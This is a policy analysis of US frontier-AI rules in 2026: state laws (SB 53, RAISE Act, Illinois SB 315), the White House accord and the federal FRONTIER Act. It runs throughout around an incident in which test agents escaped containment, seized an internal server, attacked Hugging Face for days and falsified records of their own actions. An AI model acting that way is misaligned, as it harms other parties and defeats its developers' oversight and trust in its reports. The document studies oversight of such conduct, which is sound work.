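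Earlier pledges have a mixed record. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, which included outside testing and better security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17 percent. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company that kept its commitments without disclosing that it had would score lower than it should.

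Anthropic's case is more troubling because its promise was unusually specific. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed that commitment, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but it had shown that a developer can withdraw a pledge when it becomes burdensome. If the developer announces the change openly, the FTC would have little basis for calling it deception.

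### Why OpenAI asked for federal rules

Anthropic's reason for removing the commitment also helps explain why a company might want a law. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't. A law that applies to every developer reduces that risk. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and 20 days later it signed an accord that put off legislation. The two positions are compatible, but a company that believed rules were urgent had reason to ask for stronger wording.

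A national law could also help OpenAI by replacing the separate requirements of California, New York and Illinois with one set. It could give the company a defense in court if the company had complied, and it could reassure business customers and investors. Large developers can spread the cost of audits and legal advice over far more revenue than a small competitor can, so strict rules could protect OpenAI's market position even if OpenAI proposed them sincerely.

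None of this makes the proposal bad, and a company's motives matter less than the text it supports. A law requiring OpenAI to report the June takeover to a competent regulator would be worth having even if it also helped OpenAI against smaller rivals, but a weak national standard that displaced stronger state laws would be harder to defend. Anthropic has even drafted its own bill.

### Who would write the standards

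Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objects that the companies would write their own rules and gain protection from antitrust law. The first part of his objection is largely accurate, since Zuckerberg circulated a draft, the six companies will meet to set standards, and each will hire its own auditor. Another critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

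The accord doesn't protect the companies from antitrust law, and a president can't grant that protection by signing a pledge. Crowell & Moring warns that the joint meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors may agree on technical standards, but courts look closely at how they do it. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to steel-conduit makers that had packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. Large AI developers could try something similar, for example by writing safety standards that models with freely downloadable weights cannot meet.

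Hawley's antitrust concern applies more directly to a possible next step, a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let industry leaders set one up. At the SEC, Clayton dealt with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organization that writes rules for stockbrokers and disciplines them. Federal law effectively makes most brokers join it, and the SEC has to approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. Courts have sometimes held that such close supervision displaces antitrust law. Without a statute, an AI version would have no compulsory membership and no regulator to correct it.

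The companies have a reasonable case for taking the lead. Their engineers know the most about how agents escape, and the companies can change a standard much faster than Congress can amend a law. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a first step that the whole industry could agree on. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President Vance defended working with companies rather than regulating them. Fear of lawsuits could also stop competitors from warning one another about a dangerous flaw.

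Congress could address that fear without giving the companies a broad exemption. A 2015 cybersecurity law let businesses share threat information without antitrust liability but did not permit them to fix prices or divide markets. A similar clause for AI could let companies share details of how an agent escaped. An agreement among rivals to train models more slowly is much harder to exempt safely, because it might prevent an accident but could also let the leading companies hold back competition.

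## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI was already subject to a California safety law, SB 53, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report this one, because most of its definition of an incident depends on deaths, injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws that had not yet taken effect, and both laws copied California's definition almost word for word.

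### What the three laws require

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after lawmakers agreed to amend it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounted. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the act much closer to SB 53. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026.

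The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
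| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers); a transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Reportable incident | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception that subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
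| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; same 24-hour rule | Same as New York |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
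| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Signed | September 29, 2025, 285 days before the break-in | December 19, 2025, 204 days before | July 6, 2026, 5 days before |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |

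The 2026 incidents did not prompt any of these laws. The attack on Hugging Face was the first to become public, ten days after Pritzker signed SB 315.

A company writes its own safety framework, which must cover ten subjects, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight while the company uses it internally. The three legislatures did not set a maximum level for that risk or explain how to isolate a test. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. That makes these laws stronger than the White House accord, which has no penalty. A company can still protect itself by promising little. It can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

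Developers must produce a transparency report only when they make a new or substantially changed model available to outsiders. OpenAI never planned to release the research model in its July test, so it did not have to produce a report for that model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. That duty covers unreleased models, but a company can meet it with very little information if it does little assessment.

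Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. The developer must give the auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, but can require it to read sensitive material on site and can limit its note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. But the auditor will mostly check whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass, as it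 could under the White House accord.

### The break-in under California's definition

The agents did not steal or alter a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the break-in injured nobody. The incident therefore falls outside the categories for stolen weights and loss of control.

The catastrophic risk category fits the agents' conduct well, because it includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and cases in which a model evades its developer's control. But a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known damage to Hugging Face was far below that threshold.

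The best argument that OpenAI had to report the incident is based on deception. SB 53 requires developers to report a frontier model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Some of OpenAI's agents had made small falsifications in the records of their own actions. The law exempts tests meant to bring out such deception, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

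However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the statute doesn't define. OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped mainly by exploiting software flaws, and that small falsifications don't make 50 deaths much more likely. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents attacking another company for days is the kind of evidence the legislature had in mind. Both readings are reasonable, but a company deciding whether to report itself has a reason to prefer the narrower one.

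News coverage also interpreted the law narrowly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cited a Politico report that the intrusion fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reached the same conclusion. The bill's supporters had given a broader impression. A 2025 California State Senate press release listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, without mentioning that someone had to be hurt.

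Even if the break-in met the definition, the deadline would have been too late to help Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, so its report would have been due 15 days later, on August 4, two weeks after it publicly announced its role. If the June takeover of an internal service had also counted, the 15 days would have run from July 5 to July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

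The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Cal OES must start producing annual summaries in January 2027, but they will be anonymized. State lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to increase transparency. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be candid, but the state could at least confirm whether a company had reported an incident that was already public.

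SB 53 gave OpenAI's employees some protection in July. It bars developers from punishing staff who handle incident risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee who disagreed with the decision to continue testing after the June 27 alert could have used that channel. But the agents reached Hugging Face's servers two weeks after the alert, so a quarterly report to directors could easily have come too late.

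### The New York and Illinois texts

If the amended RAISE Act had been in force in July, whether OpenAI had to report the break-in would again have depended on the disputed category for deception. The act's shorter deadline would have given OpenAI until July 23 to report it, but this would have made little difference because OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

New York's law also has a geographic limit. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the test, to customers in New York. But it never released the other, a research model, and could argue that the act didn't cover that model unless the company had developed or run it in the state. Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours but doesn't have this limit, so a duty to report would have been easier to establish there, if the incident met the definition at all.

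New York's original text would probably have worked much better. The version that the State Senate passed in 2025 counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident when this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have had to inform the attorney general within 72 hours of discovering an incident, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. If the June takeover of an internal service counted, OpenAI's report would have been due before the break-in.

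The original text would also have been in force in time, since it was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after becoming law. The amendments narrowed the definition and moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. Andrews, writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Under the original text, OpenAI could still have argued that the takeover of an internal service did not demonstrate a greater risk of critical harm, or that the act did not cover its test. Without the compromise, Hochul might have vetoed the bill. But the original RAISE Act came closer than any other enacted text to requiring a warning before the attack.

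State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident if Newsom had signed it. His claim is plausible because SB 1047's definition also included autonomous behavior that no user had requested. Wiener has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but the New York text gives his argument some independent support.

### What changed in the states after July

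In late August, about a month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune reported. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections to stop models from bypassing a developer's own security.

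The law would then clearly cover the tests that went wrong, even if no one had died. But the quoted proposal covers monitoring and security, not reporting. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff let the test continue. A duty to tell the state what the monitoring found, or to stop the test, would have addressed that failure more directly.

OpenAI also made its request late, leaving California's legislature about a week to amend the law before finishing its regular work for the year on August 31. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, although the legislature can act faster if two-thirds of each house agree.

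On September 4, Wiener and two other state legislators, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They called the agents' behavior "alarming" and a warning shot. All three legislators come from states with their own AI laws, yet they asked for a voluntary agreement. Companies can agree to a pact within weeks, as they did at the White House later that month, but the legislators could not enforce one.

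California also enacted two laws in September on the outsiders who check AI companies' work. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. Both bills date from February 2025, before the break-ins, so the break-ins didn't prompt them but may have made them easier to pass.

Senator Jerry McNerney's early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defense in some lawsuits over injury or property damage if their model had passed review by a state-approved body. This would give companies a reason to seek outside review, but it could also reward them for finding a lenient reviewer. Early drafts of AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addressed conflicts of interest by requiring auditors to register with the state and restricting their financial ties to the companies they examined.

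Rules like these could fill a gap in Illinois, which will require developers to hire auditors but won't license the auditors. In California, SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside assessors but not to hire any, so better-qualified auditors would make little difference at a company that chose not to use them. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 applied to OpenAI in July, because California had not yet enacted them.

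New York may be able to close the reporting gap sooner than California. Its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this rulemaking power as one of the main differences between the two laws. The office could try to use it to require reports of escaped agents and near misses, though developers might argue that the RAISE Act doesn't authorize such a rule. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three of SB 53's definitions by January 2027, but the definition of a critical safety incident isn't among them. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' laws, so their regulators will depend less on state budgets.

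### How a state rule becomes a national one

A developer can't easily train one model for California and a less safe one for Ohio. If it improves its test security to satisfy one state, customers and potential victims everywhere benefit. California has particular influence because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 would affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

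States also copy one another. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. By 2018 every state had such a law, although Congress had not passed a general national one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar common model emerging for frontier AI. But states can copy a law's flaws as well. All three states' definitions leave out most incidents in which an agent escapes and harms only computer systems, so the two later laws did little to close the gap in the first.

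Federal guidance could become part of these state laws. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet them. This could make voluntary NIST guidance legally binding on companies that opt in. The October practices probably don't qualify because they set no comparable deadline for reporting to the government, but a later version could.

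New York has a similar clause but would still require copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal text only if it also requires independent audits.

The main objection to this system is that differing state rules burden developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork. From January 2027, a developer may have to report one incident to four offices in three states, including two in Illinois. It will also have to renew its registration every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. During a security emergency, the experts trying to stop an agent might also have to help lawyers complete several forms.

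The burden looks modest for now. The definitions are nearly identical, so a company could write one report within 72 hours and send it to every office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* noted that New York's changes could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection would be stronger if New York's regulator wrote very different rules or many more states adopted their own definitions. Several federal bills would replace state laws on this subject, on very different terms.

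### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 objected to the patchwork of state AI laws. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal rules. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws risked losing some federal broadband funding.

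The three states went ahead with their laws after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. California has continued to implement SB 53.

The best-known lawsuits concern other kinds of AI law. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge declined to block that law while the case continued. In April 2026, xAI sued Colorado over a law on algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the Justice Department sought to join the case on xAI's side. Neither case directly decides whether a state can require a developer to report an escaped agent.

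A challenge to SB 53 on commerce grounds would be difficult to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to strike down the law just because it changed how out-of-state businesses operated. SB 53 also applies the same rules to developers inside and outside California. A challenger would have a better case if a state tried to control a test run entirely elsewhere on a model nobody in the state could use.

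A free speech argument may be more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that having to publish a framework also forces it to express opinions on a controversial subject. The state could more easily defend requiring a confidential report that an agent had broken into another company, since such a report consists mainly of facts. The reporting duty, which is the most relevant to the July break-in, may therefore also be one of the least likely to be struck down, if California widens the definition enough for the duty to apply.

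The administration could also weaken SB 53 without winning a lawsuit. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. An agency could try to use that exception by signing a testing agreement with secrecy terms that bar the company from reporting an incident to California.

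## The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The main federal bill on frontier models reached the House on July 23, 2026, ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, named it the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Unlike the state laws, it would make developers report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. Had it been in force that month, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of tracing it to its own agents. The bill would also let the Commerce Department halt work on a model, but only to prevent a disaster much larger than the break-in.

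LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee.

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Two higher tiers depend on a company's revenue and spending, including those of its affiliates. Each tier keeps the duties of the tier below and adds more.

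| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency report with each new or substantially changed model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework, annual outside audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
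| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier. The Act's spending test would also cover a laboratory that spends billions of investors' dollars before it sells much, which the states' test of $500 million in annual revenue would not. But a company has to meet both of the Act's tests, so a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by rule but not lower them. If training became cheaper, a dangerous model could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could lower them to cover it.

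A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in the three states. Unlike in those states, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a developer could no longer protect itself by promising very little. The bill lists nine subjects for the framework, including risk thresholds, the security of model weights and incident response. It leaves out one subject on California's list, the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight during internal use. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that evades control, so a careful developer would probably address the subject anyway.

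An auditor would check each year whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework. The rules on the auditor's independence and access closely resemble those in Illinois. The first framework and the first audit would be due a year after enactment.

Developers would have to report an incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, so Hugging Face could have reported its unidentified intruder. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public.

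A developer that broke these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. The penalty would apply to every frontier developer, while the states penalize only large ones. The U.S. attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports.

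### Licensed verifiers

An IVO would have a harder job than the annual auditor because it would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally. To get a license, it would have to show the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request.

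The IVO would report its findings at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften them first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. If it concluded that a model's poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

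In a Q&A about the June draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same kinds of technology as the laboratories they examine. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department would struggle to hire enough specialists of its own.

The standard verifiers would apply is much vaguer than an accounting rule. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a devastating cyberattack. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could pick the one that was more optimistic about benefits.

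The bill tries to discourage leniency by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its license if it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But people harmed by a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Insurers might refuse to cover the work without that protection, but it leaves the threat of losing a license as the main incentive for IVOs to be careful.

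The IVO's advice also isn't binding in itself. A developer must describe what it has done or plans to do about a recommendation, but the bill leaves it to later rules to decide when the developer must correct a problem. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting from the day the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on the work. Since the licensing rules could take 180 days, the hiring deadline would probably fall at least 18 months after enactment.

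### How an emergency order works

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model by emergency order. An order could stop all work on the model or only part of it, such as one kind of test or any use without a particular safeguard. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

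The process would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to notify the company first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary could act without warning but would have to explain why in writing and let the company fix the problem promptly afterwards. The order would bind the company as soon as the company received it and would last at most 45 days. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

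The company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The Secretary would have to show the company the evidence behind the order and prove that it was adequate. The weakness is that the Secretary, who issued the order, would also decide whether the evidence supports it.

To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The final order would require a written finding with the facts and main reasons, plus a technical assessment if the department had published methods for making one. If the company had asked for a hearing, the hearing decision would have to come first. If it asked on day 10 and received the decision on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue the final order. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it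 repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The Secretary would have to lift it once the company met the order's conditions or the danger passed.

Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. The company could then sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. The judge could overturn the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or unlawful, a standard that usually favors the government. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, then as the bill is worded, no court could review it except on constitutional grounds, even though a 45-day halt could ruin a product launch.

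Congress would at least hear of every order within three days. An order's restrictions would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison.

In return, no federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders under older laws, but it would leave the government without a fallback if this procedure proved too slow.

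### An office created by a definition

Critics point out that the bill does little to create the office that would run most of this system. One entry in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary and provides that the Secretary of Commerce will fill the post. No other section sets up an office, authorizes money for it or lets it pay specialists more than the normal federal salary. The office could charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them.

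The Under Secretary would have a heavy workload from the start, with 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for IVOs, define which changes to a model or framework trigger new disclosures, and set up confidential channels for two kinds of report. All the rules would have to go through public comment. The Under Secretary's office would then review incident reports, license IVOs and advise the Secretary on emergency orders.

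The June draft had given most of these tasks to the center now called CAISSI, along with a much larger budget and the power to pay technical experts above the usual scale. The July bill doesn't mention the center. Congress could still fund the center separately, because the sponsors divided their June draft into several bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved 11 of them in July. But the FRONTIER Act doesn't connect the new office with the federal staff who already test frontier models.

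Presidents normally nominate under secretaries of commerce, and the Senate confirms them. Letting the Secretary alone choose this one would save months, which matters with a 180-day deadline. It would also deny senators a chance to question the person who would license the industry's inspectors.

Under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, an agency missed such a deadline, which delayed the duty to report. The FRONTIER Act is less exposed to this kind of delay because the statute itself defines a reportable incident and sets the 72-hour limit. However, developers would have to file reports through the Under Secretary's channel, so the duty could still be delayed if the office opened late.

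### The break-in under the July definitions

SB 53 probably didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face because it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk and three kinds of incident that don't have to cause harm: unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, "loss of control" of a frontier model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

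"Loss of control" describes the break-in best. After getting past the barriers meant to keep them offline, hundreds of agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time. That argument is weak because OpenAI didn't know it needed to shut them down. A definition would still prevent disputes in less obvious cases, and Congress could use the definition of control incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

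OpenAI might also argue that its unreleased research model was outside the bill, which covers models that someone has made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. But other parts of the bill regulate internal use, which would make little sense if unreleased models weren't covered. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack.

The exclusion for tests would make almost no difference. As in California's law, it applies only to deception that the developer designed the evaluation to bring out, and OpenAI's test was not designed to bring out deception. The exclusion doesn't cover loss of control, so a developer that deliberately tested whether a model would escape would have to report a real escape. The bill leaves unclear whether an escape into a decoy network would count.

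OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 23 and would have added little to what the company told the public on July 21. A report on the June takeover of OpenAI's internal service, due by July 8, could have been far more useful. Agents that seize administrator control of their operator's server fit the phrase "loss of control" reasonably well. The agents' unauthorized use of the internet in May is a weaker example. Even an early report might not have helped Hugging Face directly, because the bill doesn't require a developer to notify victims.

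An emergency order would have been much harder to justify. The agents' conduct qualified, since it was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control, but the known damage fell far short of the threshold. The legal test also covers what might happen, so the Secretary could have argued that worse damage was possible. Developers around the world download models and data from Hugging Face, and the agents had administrator-level access there. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Tampered files on Hugging Face might have spread in a similar way if they were popular.

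However, there is no sign the agents attempted this, and the Secretary would have needed to show that the risk was present or impending. On July 8, when an order could have prevented the break-in, the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, and a billion-dollar disaster would have looked speculative. By the time OpenAI identified its agents, the break-in had been over for a week. Another group of its agents had attacked OpenAI's research systems on July 19, which might have supported a provisional order against further cyber tests.

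The July bill therefore sets a low threshold for reporting and a very high one for stopping work, and it grants only modest powers in between. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment from a very large developer's IVO. If an IVO had learned of the June takeover on July 5 and immediately withdrawn an earlier favorable finding, it would have had until July 12 to report. The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. An IVO working inside OpenAI in May would have had a better chance of reporting in time, but only if it had asked for the right records.

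None of these duties existed in July. Even if the bill had become law the day it was introduced, the Under Secretary would have had until January 19, 2027 to open the reporting channel.

### What the incidents changed

The sponsors published or proposed new language before and after the break-ins became public. The differences between the versions are the best available evidence of how the incidents affected the bill.

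| Date in 2026 | Version | Main changes | Incidents public by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Starting point: incident reports within 15 days, licensed IVOs, three-year block on state laws about AI development | None of the break-ins |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Reports within 72 hours, emergency orders, new Under Secretary, narrower preemption | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face |
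| August | Rep. Subramanyam's proposal | Explicit containment requirements | Also Anthropic's first three incidents and Meta's |
| November 19 | Rep. Trahan's revisions | Near misses, incidents a developer should have known about, corrective orders, stronger state laws kept | Also Anthropic's fourth incident, Google's, and further OpenAI incidents |

Much of the FRONTIER Act was already in the 269-page June draft, which included safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and checks by licensed auditors every six months. The draft also used the same thresholds for catastrophic risk, more than 50 people or $1 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the July bill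 as part of the same broader framework.

The dates suggest that the changes between June and July were not a response to the Hugging Face attack. The sponsors' summary of the July bill already describes emergency orders, and its file name includes July 21, the day OpenAI announced its role in the attack. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also gives a Tuesday, apparently July 21, as the day of introduction. Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 that an unidentified AI system had attacked it, which might have influenced some last-minute wording, but the sponsors are very unlikely to have invented a detailed procedure for emergency orders in five days.

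Criticism of the June draft is a better explanation for many of the changes. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported objections from the AFL-CIO and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The sponsors then negotiated with some of the critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but praised the July bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions in a statement archived by Capitol Releases, which collects lawmakers' press statements. According to another statement in the archive, Public Knowledge also came to view the bill more favorably.

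Attitudes in Washington had also begun to shift before the break-ins. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. That might help explain why a bill with three Republican sponsors would let a cabinet secretary shut down a model.

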